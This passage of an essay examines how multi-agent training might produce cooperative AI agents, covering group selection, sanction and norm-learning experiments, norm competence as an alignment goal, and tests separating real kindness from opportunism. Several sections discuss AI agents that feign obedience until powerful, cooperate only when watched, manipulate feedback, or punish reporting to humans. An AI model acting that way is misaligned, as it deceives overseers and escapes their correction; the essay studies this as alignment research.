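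The networks worked less well when their inputs were the rewards agents expected in the future instead of the rewards they had recently received. Training was less stable, probably because agents had to learn good predictions before the extra reward was meaningful. In Harvest, these agents also fined each other more and shared the rewards less equally.

Some conditions of the experiment would be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory. Every agent had perfect knowledge of the others' rewards. The matchmaker needed an honest measure of cooperation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is not normally available, and sharing a reward network requires one developer to give every player the same motive. The experiment also doesn't show how these agents would behave in a mixed group, because they never trained alongside an agent with a different reward network.

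This is a change of reward, because the same events would no longer earn the same score. The developers still did not write down what the agents should value. They chose which information the reward network received and which outcome determined its survival, and their control over the result depends on that outcome.

### Selecting groups instead of individuals

Selecting for individual success can have the opposite effect from selecting for group success. The animal breeder William Muir bred hens for egg production in two ways. In one, he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and in the other, from all the hens in the most productive cages. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14 Group Selection in the Laboratory*, an essay by a supporter of group selection, the first method lowered egg production, while the second raised it by 160% in six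 generations.

The most productive hen in a cage often got there by attacking its neighbours, which then laid fewer eggs. When Muir bred from the top hen in each cage, the hens became increasingly aggressive, while breeding from whole cages favoured peaceful hens. Cagemates were sisters under both methods, so kinship alone cannot explain the difference, although it helped by making some cages consistently more peaceful than others. Copying the top scorer from each group of AI agents is equivalent to breeding from the top hen in each cage.

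Group selection is much harder in nature, where nobody picks the groups. A fox that has fewer cubs leaves rabbits for every fox, including those that breed without restraint. Some biologists in the first half of the twentieth century and later nevertheless believed that predators restrain their breeding to avoid eating all their prey. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a 2007 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how demanding the conditions for group selection are. In one simulation, altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3%, groups of pure altruists were twice as fit as purely selfish groups, each group had 25 members, and migrants replaced 20% of those that died. Altruists survived alongside selfish individuals, but they disappeared when either the group size or the fitness loss from altruism doubled.

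Experimenters can create the conditions that nature lacks in a laboratory, and developers can do the same by training agents in small, separate groups. Whether selection then produces cooperation depends on what the experimenter measures.

### The flour beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection with flour beetles. Every 37 days he bred some lines from the laboratory populations with the most adults and others from those with the fewest. The effect appeared within three or four generations, and the selected populations at times differed from the unselected ones by more than 200%.

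Yudkowsky's essay reports that adult beetles in the groups selected for low numbers evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Wade's own tests also found differences in fertility, development time and body weight. But cannibalism contributed to the low numbers, and it met the experimenter's criterion just as well as laying fewer eggs would have.

Selection within the groups makes this result less surprising. A beetle that lays fewer eggs leaves fewer offspring than its neighbours, so selection within the group acts against restraint in every generation. A beetle that eats its neighbours' young gets a meal and removes competitors, so cannibalism can benefit the individual while reducing the population. In the control populations, which Wade did not select as groups, the average number of adults fell from over 200 to about 50 in nine intervals.

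Yudkowsky argues that the biologists who expected restraint started with an outcome they found beautiful and then looked for a reason nature would produce it. If they had asked what selection for small populations would most easily produce, they might have thought of cannibalism. Developers could make the same mistake by picturing kind agents and then looking for an environment that could produce them.

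Selecting for an outcome can still be useful when nobody knows how to achieve it. The supporter of group selection who describes Muir's hens also took part in an experiment on plants grown in pots with a mixture of soil microbes. The researchers repeatedly started new pots with soil from under the largest plants in one line and the smallest in another. The two lines diverged, although nobody had specified which microbes to favour. Muir's method worked for a similar reason. Hens that injure each other lay fewer eggs, so it was difficult for a cage to produce a high total without peaceful hens, whereas a beetle population can easily be small without restraint.

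A group's total reward is therefore a risky criterion for cooperation, since a group can raise it by uncooperative means. In Baker's Oasis, total reward rose while two agents kept a third away from the food, so selecting groups by total reward would favour this exclusion. A developer could also count the worst-off agent's reward, but would then be specifying more of what good behaviour is.

The measure of cooperation in Wang and colleagues' Harvest has a similar weakness. Agents that hold back earn less than their co-players, but so do agents that are bad at finding apples or that others have fined, and the matchmaker could have grouped all of them as cooperators. The groups still sustained their harvest, perhaps because the program still copied agents based on their earnings, so an agent that was merely incompetent could be grouped with cooperators but would not be copied often.

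## Norms and sanctions: cooperating because others enforce it

Developers who control matching can keep cooperators together, but people also cooperate in crowds that nobody has sorted. A commuter who jumps a queue may never see the others again, yet someone will probably object. Third-party punishment, in which bystanders punish people who have wronged others, gives strangers a reason to cooperate even if they meet only once. Some researchers want AI agents to learn to follow and enforce rules this way, and a few think this skill should replace instilled values as the goal of alignment.

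### What a norm is

A norm is a shared standard of behaviour, and others notice and sanction people who break it. A sanction is an act that conveys approval or disapproval, such as a frown, a bad review or a fine. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) add that the sanctioning must be conventional, meaning that people keep it up because of precedent, and must hold across a large group of strangers. Under this definition, a couple's private rule about who cooks is not a norm. Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs. Others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in a conversation.

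Norms differ from shared habits because people enforce them. Female fruit flies that watch others mate with males of a certain colour come to prefer that colour, and the preference can spread into a local tradition. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* uses this case to examine whether conformity alone can make a norm. By the definition above, the flies would also have to sanction those that choose differently.

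Norms also differ from rules that a designer writes into the environment. In the Barcelona group's donation game, an agent that took apples it didn't need lost points automatically, whether or not another agent saw it. A norm against taking unneeded apples would exist only as long as other agents noticed and objected.

Acting on a value, unlike following a social norm, doesn't depend on what other people do or approve of. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow social norms on the condition that others who matter to them also follow or approve of them, whereas many writers consider moral norms unconditional. Someone who returns a lost wallet only because their friends would disapprove of keeping it is following a norm, while someone who would return it even if all their friends were thieves is acting on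 a value. People can also come to want to follow their group's norms as an end in itself, but what they then want to do still depends on the group.

### How large a sanction must be

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 3 for cooperating. Suppose that others catch such a defection with probability p and impose a sanction that costs the defector F points. Defecting is then worth 5 − pF on average, so cooperating pays when

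pF > 2

| Chance of being caught | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 200 |

The group can also exclude a defector from later rounds of mutual cooperation instead of fining it. The defector then loses 3 points for each round it misses. At p = 0.5, the exclusion must last at least two rounds to deter defection.

Sanctions must be larger if observers sometimes punish cooperators by mistake. If this happens with probability q, cooperating is worth 3 − qF, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 2. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the sanction must exceed 5 instead of 4.

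What the norm forbids also matters. If it forbids all defection, defecting against a defector earns 1 − pF and cooperating earns 0, so cooperation is the dominant choice once pF exceeds 2. If the norm permits defection against defectors, as the two successful reputation norms in Chiva Gil's study did, defecting against a defector still earns 1, while cooperating earns 0. Mutual defection then remains an equilibrium, so the sanction can protect existing cooperation but can't start it.

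### Who pays for punishing

This assumes that somebody imposes the sanction, which takes time and effort and may provoke retaliation. Suppose that 20 agents meet in random pairs, that an agent loses 1 point by punishing an offender, and that the offender then cooperates in its next round. The offender's next partner, if it cooperates, gets 3 points instead of 0. But the punisher has only a 1 in 19 chance of being that partner, so it loses 1 point for an expected gain of about 0.16. The expected gain would exceed the loss only if the offender cooperated for at least seven rounds.

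When one agent punishes a defector, the rest of the group shares the benefit without contributing anything. Each agent therefore does better by leaving the punishing to others, although all of them do worse if nobody punishes. This second social dilemma is known as the second-order free-rider problem. The problem is smaller under direct reciprocity, because the victim who retaliates is also the one who will meet the offender again.

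A group could punish members who fail to punish offenders. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls informal rules about how to enforce norms metanorms, and reports that they vary substantially across societies. But metanorms also need enforcers, so the problem of who will punish recurs one level up. Enforcement may take less effort at that level, because when nearly everyone complies, there are few offenders to punish and few people who fail to punish them.

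The other solutions make punishing easier or compensate the punisher. Criticism takes little effort. Taxes can pay for police, though people then have a reason to evade taxes. Some individuals may want to punish, like the envious agent in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest, which fined overharvesters even though this reduced its own reward. Most of the experiments on norms give agents a reward for correct punishment, which avoids the second dilemma without solving it.

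### Practising on a pointless rule

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) used such a reward to study how agents learn to enforce rules and comply with them. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate one, the berries it collected were worth only 1 point each. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

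Agents could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In worlds with a taboo, an agent that ate a forbidden berry was marked by a change of colour that only the other agents could see. Any agent that hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. A forbidden berry is worth at most 4 points, so eating one loses points on average whenever the chance of being hit for it exceeds about 11% (4 divided by 35).

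The researchers compared three worlds. The first had no taboos, the second had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the third had an additional taboo on a harmless berry, which they call a silly rule. Agents learned to avoid the poison only in the worlds with a taboo, and after the early stages of training they also earned more total reward there, even counting the reward lost to punishment.

The silly rule improved the results further, but only for a while. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, total reward was significantly higher with two taboos than with one taboo during three of the middle periods. After a correction for the ten comparisons, the difference remained significant in two of those periods.

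Köster and colleagues explain this by the difference between enforcing a rule and complying with it. An enforcer recognises, chases and aims at a marked agent in the same way whatever rule it has broken, but agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo creates more offenders early in training, so agents get more practice at punishing. Once they punish quickly and reliably, eating a forbidden berry brings an immediate penalty, and agents learn to avoid the poisonous ones sooner.

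To test this, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object and turned off their learning. Agents from the world with two taboos punished a marked player more and avoided the poisonous berry more. Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 across the 15 populations with one taboo, but −0.39 across the 15 with two, which is weak enough to be due to chance.

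In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some populations with only the useful taboo learned to punish accurately but later went back to zapping innocent agents, while populations that also had the silly rule did not. The silly rule also tended to help more when there were more players or when the poison was harder to identify, though the pattern was uneven.

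The idea came from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which models a different advantage of silly rules. Members of a group need to know whether it still enforces its important rules, but those may rarely be broken. Silly rules give members more chances to find out. In the model, groups with more silly rules get higher payoffs if the rules impose no burden.

In Köster and colleagues' world, berries were plentiful and the useful taboo protected each agent from its own mistake, so the agents did not face a social dilemma. The designers also chose the taboos, marked every offender and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. The experiment therefore shows how practice helps agents build a system of enforcement when punishing is already rewarded, but not how a group would come to forbid defection.

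### Learning what the group forbids

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents determine what the norm would be. One of their games, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and berries of three colours. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster its berries grow, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time away from eating. The group therefore has to agree on a colour and stop agents from leaving the planting to others.

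Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so others can recognise a free-rider. Agents can zap each other. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and deducts 10 points.

Every agent can see a public record of each occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, including what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent now sees. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts punishment, a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not, and no penalty for not zapping.

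The results come from 20 runs of the harvest game and 10 runs of a version of Clean Up in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean. In both games, agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. In the harvest game, the leading colour's share rose above 50% on average. Agents with the classifier did not zap each other less than ordinary learners did, so the improvement came from when they zapped. In the harvest game, they were more likely to punish agents that weren't planting the dominant colour.

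The mechanism amplifies chance patterns in which agents get punished. If, early in training, agents happen to punish free-riders and spare those that plant blue, the classifiers learn this pattern, the bonus reinforces it and the group settles on blue. Some populations ended up with mostly blue berries, although every agent would have preferred a field of red or green.

After 50 million steps, the researchers froze the classifiers that the agents used to learn the norm. When the classifiers kept learning in the pollution game, the group's return rose quickly and then fell, possibly because agents forget how to recognise an offence that nobody commits any more. When each agent learned only from the sanctions it had seen itself, the group did better than ordinary learners but worse than with the public record.

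This method changes the reward, since the same events score differently once zapping earns a bonus or a penalty. But the designers specified only a motive to punish as the group does, and the agents determined what the group punished. The method could suit agents with different owners, because a public record of sanctions doesn't require anyone to reveal their agent's reward. People could also sanction agents this way, for example by honking at a self-driving car. Each owner would still have to give its agent a motive to spend time policing others, and a selfish owner would leave it out, so the second-order dilemma would reappear among the owners.

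### An institution in the training world

Groups of people often avoid a bad or confused norm by letting someone declare the rule. Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, in *Altared Environments*, a paper for a machine-learning workshop, added such an institution to the harvest game. An altar in the centre of the map displays the colour that the community wants. An agent that steps on it keeps the display in memory. The researchers trained 16 agents in three versions of the game, and being zapped cost 10 points in all of them:

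| Condition | What agents can see | What an agent gets for zapping |
|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | No rule | 0 |
| Hidden rule | No rule | +10 if the target isn't red, −10 if it is |
| Altar | Red berries on the altar | +10 if the target isn't red, −10 if it is |

With free sanctioning, the agents failed to agree on a colour. With either the hidden rule or the altar, over 95% of the field was a single colour by the middle of an episode. The groups with the altar earned the most. This comparison left out the points agents gained or lost by zapping others, but included what they lost by being zapped.

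Of the two groups with a rule, the one with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing free-riders, and several of its agents stopped planting or planted other colours. In the group with the altar, correct punishments kept increasing during training, and more agents planted red. Continued punishment matters because each agent is tempted to stop planting once the field is red. *Punish and Voice* describes a similar effect in people playing a game in which they contribute to a common fund. Punishment raised cooperation when players combined it with messages that signalled the norm.

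It is hard to tell how much the altar contributed, because it displayed red throughout the experiment and agents could learn from their rewards alone to punish everyone who wasn't red. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that seeing the altar helped agents connect the rule to those rewards, but testing this would require changing the colour and checking whether the agents' behaviour changed. The researchers expect agents that have learned to read an altar to adapt quickly to communities with other rules, but leave this to future work. The paper doesn't state how many training runs the results come from.

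### Norm competence as the goal of alignment

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote the silly-rule and altar papers, wants alignment research to pursue a goal other than instilling values, which developers now mostly try to do through human feedback or written principles. Trivedi and colleagues object that nobody can write down all human values and norms, that these keep changing, and that people disagree about them. They add that AI developers have no legitimate authority to choose them for everyone else.

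Trivedi and colleagues argue that people solve their own alignment problem without giving everyone the same values. Someone who moves to another country can learn its rules about tipping, queuing and noise, follow them and eventually help enforce them. They call this ability normative competence. It depends on normative infrastructure, the institutions that state the rules and support their enforcement.

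The theory behind this comes from Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In their model, a group needs a shared way to classify acts as punishable or not, and enough enforcement to deter the punishable ones. Medieval Iceland had a shared classification but no public enforcers. An official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful, and citizens had to shun outlaws and could seize their property. Agents in such a system can have different goals, as long as they know the classification and expect others to act on it.

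Leibo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think much alignment research assumes that people share an objective beneath their disagreements, which an AI could discover and serve. In their view, societies work despite deep disagreement because courts, laws and customs manage conflict. Instead of alignment, they aim for appropriateness, the shared sense of what conduct suits a situation. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a customer-service assistant, even if both run on the same model.

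They add that language models have made this goal more practical. In 2016, safety researchers used the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and worried that nobody could specify all such common-sense limits in a reward. A language model can already make this distinction, and a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues think such systems mostly fail by forgetting their role.

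Their 2025 follow-up is *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, an essay that turns the theory into four design principles:

- AI systems should get rich information about where they are and whom they are dealing with.
- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits set by wider society.
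- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after release.
- Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what counts as appropriate.

Leibo and colleagues expect power-seeking in any large society of agents and doubt that developers can remove the drive from each AI system. They would put more effort into monitoring, sanctions and divided authority, so that no single agent or coalition can dominate. If an AI tries to manipulate the feedback it learns from, they would make that feedback more decentralised, so that attacks strengthen it. They present this as a design goal and do not demonstrate a mechanism that achieves it.

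If they are right, developers would not have to grow lasting kindness in their agents. They could instead build agents that learn the rules of any community, and society would give those agents reasons to follow them. This avoids premise 3 of the argument for growing cooperation, which requires a lasting disposition, but cooperation then depends on how strong the institutions are. It also leaves open what agents do when nobody can sanction them.

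The experiments support only part of this programme. Agents can learn to enforce and obey a rule, and practice with one taboo seems to help with another. But normative competence also means adapting to new rules, and none of the three experiments moved trained agents into a community with different rules. Köster and colleagues fixed the taboos for each population, Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers, and the altar always displayed red.

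### Bad norms and the wrong enforcers

An agent that is good at following norms will also follow bad ones. Leibo and colleagues accept this in their 2024 paper, noting that slave-owning societies considered slavery appropriate. They also cite evidence that women do a disproportionate share of unrewarding tasks at work, such as administrative chores, because others expect them to accept these tasks. Sanctions can also make harmful conduct the best choice. For example, if a group reliably fines anyone who helps an outsider, its members do best by refusing to help. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 article, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups."

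The agents in these experiments had no way to object to a rule. Köster and colleagues' agents learned to avoid the harmless berry as well as the poisonous one, and they earned the same reward for hitting an offender over either berry. In Vinitsky and colleagues' harvest game, agents in some populations punished each other into growing berries that none of them preferred. Norms can also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of a robot that is trained on children's stories that are 10 or 20 years old and may learn ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned.

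The defenders can reply that the values a developer instils may also be bad, parochial or outdated, and that changing them may require retraining the model, whereas a community can revise a rule and let its agents learn the new one. Leibo and colleagues argue in the 2025 essay that even supposedly neutral principles reflect the moral assumptions of the people who write them. They would still let communities customise their AI systems only within wider limits, and they give the condemnation of war crimes as an example of a widely held norm that protects coexistence.

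This reply is convincing against the idea that instilled values are a safer default, but accepting it means giving up some of the original position. If an AI system must refuse to follow a community's norm when it is cruel enough, the system needs a standard that does not come from that community. Somebody has to choose that standard and decide how the system applies it, which is the problem of legitimacy that Hadfield and her colleagues raised against instilled values. A short list of limits is still a specification, though it may be easier to agree on than a complete set of values.

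It also matters who enforces the norms. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers gave every agent's sanctions equal weight. In a community of 10 people and 1,000 AI agents that all sanctioned equally often, only about 1% of the recorded sanctions would come from people, and new agents would learn almost entirely what the other agents punish. The agents could, for example, punish reporting another agent's mistakes to a human. Sharing authority among users, platforms and regulators addresses this only if people hold that authority and their sanctions still have consequences for the agents. In a public record of sanctions, human disapproval would need extra weight, and the designers would have to decide how much.

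## Disposition or strategy: what a cooperating agent has learned

An agent that follows whatever norms its neighbours enforce behaves well only while they can enforce them. The third premise of the argument for growing cooperation is that agents acquire something more lasting, a disposition to cooperate that does not depend on current rewards or punishments. But training responds only to what an agent does, so an agent that cooperates because it currently benefits can receive the same reward as one that would keep cooperating without the benefit.

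### Four agents that behave alike in training

Suppose that an agent trains in long matches of the standard prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Its partners play tit-for-tat, and bystanders fine every defection 1 point. At least four kinds of agent would cooperate here:

- **The altruist** cares about its partner and adds a fraction w of the partner's payoff to its own. Defecting against a cooperator gains it 2 points and costs the partner 3, so even without the fine it cooperates once w exceeds 2/3.
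- **The reciprocator** follows tit-for-tat as a fixed rule, whether or not the rule pays.
- **The sanction-avoider** keeps away from anything that brings a fine, however much it could gain by accepting one.
- **The opportunist** maximises its own total. The fine alone does not deter it, because 5 − 1 is still more than 3, but it would lose more by provoking a partner it will meet many more times.

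Each of them earns 3 points a round, so, as in CoinRun, the reward doesn't favour any one of them. Which one emerges depends on other things, such as which behaviour the network learns first.

### Four tests

To tell the agents apart, a tester has to remove the reasons for cooperating that do not come from caring about the partner. Four situations do this in different ways:

- **Known last round.** The agent knows that it will not meet this partner again, but bystanders still impose the fine.
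- **Anonymity.** The agent meets a stranger once, and nobody else can see or record what it does.
- **No retaliation.** The partner keeps cooperating whatever the agent does, and bystanders still impose the fine.
- **Large gap in power.** The agent needs nothing from its partner, and nobody can resist or fine it, now or later.

| | Known last round | Anonymity | No retaliation | Large gap in power |
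|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates if it cares enough |
| **Reciprocator** | Cooperates if the partner just did | Cooperates, because its rule starts that way | Cooperates | May stop, because it gets nothing to return |
| **Sanction-avoider** | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Opportunist** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

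The altruist and the reciprocator differ only in the last column. A tester could separate them earlier only by using a partner that had defected by mistake or one with nothing to offer. The altruist's result in that column depends on the stakes. If a powerful agent can take 100 points from a partner who loses 100, an altruist with w = 0.7 takes them, because it counts the partner's loss as only 70. The same agent would have cooperated in every round of the dilemma. Training therefore shows only that an agent cares enough to resist the temptations it has met, and an agent with great power will face larger ones.

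The sanction-avoider might do better than the table suggests, because the agents that Köster and colleagues trained with two taboos were better at avoiding the poisonous berry even when alone. But their learning was switched off during that test, so they could not learn that no one was there to punish them.

Cooperating with a stranger is weaker evidence of altruism than it seems. Reciprocity depends on future exchanges, as Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) note, but an agent often cannot be sure whether there will be any. Suppose its partner cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects, and each round of a repeated match has a 90% chance of being followed by another. If the agent mistakes a repeated match for a single round and defects, it gets 14 points on average instead of 30. If it mistakes a single round for a repeated match and cooperates, it gets 3 instead of 5.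 Even a selfish agent therefore does better on average by cooperating whenever the chance of a repeated match is above 1 in 9. Some evolutionary researchers use this difference between the two mistakes to explain why people cooperate with strangers in the laboratory. To distinguish altruism from caution, a test has to convince the agent that the round is the last.

Economists have run similar tests on people. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with repeated games of a fixed length to separate two explanations for cooperation, altruism and reputation building. A good reputation doesn't help a player in a single round with a stranger, so any cooperation there needs another explanation.

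Training agents in these situations makes matters worse if they are still scored on their own payoffs. In a known last round with a cooperative partner, the opportunist earns 4 and the altruist earns 3, so training moves the agent towards opportunism. Developers therefore have to reserve such situations for testing or change the reward in them.

### The obedient chief executive

An opportunist with long-term goals is harder to catch, because it may see a reason to pass the tests. In Ngo's *Multi-agent safety*, for example, an AI chief executive keeps its drive for resources but feigns obedience until it has more power. To the company, it looks the same as an AI that has lost that drive.

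Ngo thinks an agent is more likely to hide a drive than to lose it, because pretending to obey takes only one additional inference. He expects this problem mainly with drives that help in almost any situation, such as the drives to gather resources and build coalitions.

The same objection applies to Ngo's remedy of training obedience during the long phase, since an agent may learn to obey only as a means to what it already wants. The reader who raised this saw it as the general problem of inner alignment, not a flaw specific to his plan. Another reader described an agent that is in effect a sanction-avoider, which obeys because it knows that disobedient agents die in the simulation and has nothing to fear once it leaves.

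Ngo proposed training agents on instructions early and choosing instructions that oppose their existing motives. Opposing those motives is much harder when training an agent to be a chief executive, because the job itself involves acquiring resources.

The argument about timing seems stronger. An agent that only wants as much wood as possible right now will fail when told to burn its wood, so opposing instructions do weaken simple drives. But an agent that plans ahead will burn the wood if the penalty for refusing would leave it with less wood later. Opposing instructions cannot remove this kind of agent, because obeying them is also its best plan. Early training can help if it happens before the agent can plan that far ahead.

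### When selection favours real preferences

If an opportunist can always copy a kind agent and defect when it is safe, it is hard to see why selection would ever produce kindness. Models like Alger and Weibull's, in which selection acts on preferences through the payoffs they bring, suggest that the evolution of kindness depends largely on whether others can see what an individual wants.

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews this work and gives an example with two people who fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other effort y, the first gets

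(10 − y/2)x − x²

When two people fish the same lake, each person's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. Two selfish people, who care only about their own payoff, each choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Suppose a few spiteful people arrive, who choose their effort to maximize their own payoff minus half of the other person's. A spiteful person fishes harder, at about 4.52. A selfish person who knows this cuts back to about 3.87, because fishing is less worthwhile when the other person fishes more. The spiteful person gets 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that selfish people get with each other, so spite spreads.

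The advantage comes entirely from the other person's reaction. If the spite is hidden, the selfish person keeps fishing at 4, the spiteful person chooses 4.5 and gets 15.75, and selection removes the spite. The same holds for kindness if the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, so that each person's effort makes the other's more productive. An altruist who gives the partner's payoff a weight of 1/3 then works harder, and a partner who can see this works harder too.

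| Rare newcomer | Payoff if its preferences are visible | Payoff if they are hidden | Payoff of the selfish majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful person at the lake | 16.02 | 15.75 | 16.00 |
| Altruist in the team | 44.63 | 44.14 | 44.44 |

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when preferences are hidden, individuals who pursue their own payoff resist almost any newcomer, provided that society consists of many small groups. Alger notes that this can fail in small populations, where even a single newcomer is a large enough share of the population for the others to adjust to it. The result also assumes random matching. With assortment, as in Alger and Weibull's theorem, selection on hidden preferences favours some degree of morality.

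When preferences are visible, selection does not always favour kindness. For the two games above, Alger finds that selection in the long run favours a weight on the other person's payoff of +1/3 in the team game and −0.2 at the lake. Once everybody has these preferences, the team members get about 46.9 each, which is more than selfish people would, and the people at the lake get about 15.6, which is less. These figures hold only if preferences differ solely in the weight on the other's payoff, but the direction matters for anyone who designs training worlds, because agents that can read each other's motives may evolve towards spite if the world makes them compete for a fixed stock of apples.

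The quality of the information also matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose everyone defects except a few newcomers, who cooperate only with partners they recognise as their own kind. If each newcomer recognises another only 5% of the time but never mistakes a defector for one of its own, the newcomers still average about 1.15 with each other and 1 with everybody else. The defectors always get 1, so the newcomers can spread. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, describes a general result of this kind by the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya. They showed that even outcomes where any player who deviated alone would lose, such as mutual defection, can become unstable if players occasionally see a partner's preferences in full.

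Pardo proves that this does not happen when the signal is almost uninformative, no matter how often players receive it. Suppose that 60% of newcomers and 40% of defectors wear a badge, and newcomers cooperate with anyone who wears one. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, nearly every badge they see belongs to a defector. Their average payoff is about 0.62, while the defectors' is slightly over 1. This suggests that occasional but accurate access to a partner's motives could support cooperation among AI agents better than constant access to vague hints.

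In most experiments on learning agents, the agents see each other's actions but not each other's preferences. Baker's agents came closest to seeing preferences, since each received a noisy estimate of how much its teammates valued its reward. Weis and colleagues' agents inferred a partner's strategy from the partner's moves, and an agent that does this cannot tell an altruist from a patient opportunist.

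The standard models also ignore that people often choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) objects that these models treat matching as given, although preferences influence who is matched with whom, and matching influences which preferences survive. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents did choose their partners, but based on each candidate's last action, and an opportunist can cooperate just to be chosen.

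### Emotions that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) that human emotions make preferences visible. Blushing, for example, can embarrass a liar, but people known to blush when they lie are easier to trust. Some valuable arrangements require people to commit to acts they will later have reason to avoid, like repaying a loan that nobody can enforce. A person whose conscience would visibly trouble them can make such deals, unlike a purely calculating person.

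People do seem able to predict, to some extent, whether others will cooperate. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, participants talked in small groups and then predicted each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma. They knew during the conversation that the game was coming, so defectors had reason to hide their intentions. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies, analysed all the known replications together, and confirmed that people's predictions after a brief meeting are better than chance.

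Better-than-chance accuracy may not be enough, however. Collins, reviewing Frank's later book in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, objects that faking an emotion seems fairly easy and that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Checking a partner also takes effort, which limits how far honesty can spread. With the standard payoffs, suppose that a reliable check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.6 points and lets cooperators find each other. A cooperator who checks gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points, and one who trusts everybody gets 3 times the share of cooperators. Once more than 80% of people cooperate, checking is no longer worthwhile, and unchecked defectors do better than anybody else. Below 80%, cooperators check and pair up, and their share grows. The population settles near 80% cooperators, with some defectors always present.

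*Emotions as strategic signals*, a critique of Frank's theory, raises a more basic objection. It argues that Frank relies on a version of the philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximisation, which means adopting a disposition to cooperate with others who have it too. The usual criticism of that idea is that when the moment comes to act, defecting is still better for an agent that is free to choose, so the disposition helps only if the agent cannot drop it. In people, emotions may be hard enough to switch off, but a capable AI might be able to alter its own dispositions or display whatever its partners look for. Inspecting its internals, if the tools were good enough, would give partners the kind of evidence that a blush gives in people.

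### The dispute over human kindness

People are the main evidence that selection can produce real kindness. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but parents do not love their children as a means to spread genes. Most would still love a child who somehow gave up its genome. Caring for children began as useful for reproduction and became a goal in itself, as the third premise requires. Yet this goal differs from what evolution selected for. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws on both observations to argue that developers should not expect kindness from AI agents that grow up among others.

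Soares takes the opposing view seriously. On that view, a young mind surrounded by others with their own desires has few ways to succeed without coming to care about them somewhat. There is some evidence for this, since sociopaths have not taken over the human population and no simple change to human psychology would make people much better at reproducing. People can often detect those who make deals without caring, and those who don't care do worse. Soares gives four replies.

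Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and win trust, but an agent could also do this through a record of honesty, a mind that others can read, or a full merger with its allies. An agent that can prove what it will do has less need to be kind. This fits the models of visible preferences, in which partners respond to any motive they can see, kind or not.

**The details of human kindness could have been different.** A social agent has to settle how much of another's goals to adopt, how long to be patient, which kinds of cheating to notice and when tolerance becomes friendship. Human answers to these questions reflect our particular ancestors and brains. An agent with different answers might behave in ways that people would not recognise as kind. Power corrupts people in familiar ways, and Soares expects that it might corrupt an AI in ways nobody has thought to guard against.

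Empathy may depend on how human brains work. People may model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining another person's pain could easily cause pain. An AI may have no such overlap, in which case nothing in its training would turn its knowledge of someone's suffering into a reason to help.

An AI that has learned to be kind may not stay kind after it reflects on its own motives. Suppose an AI cares about people only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and it notices that this is inconsistent. It could extend its concern to people it cannot see, or drop it altogether. The outcome depends on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts, and small differences in how it does so could have large effects.

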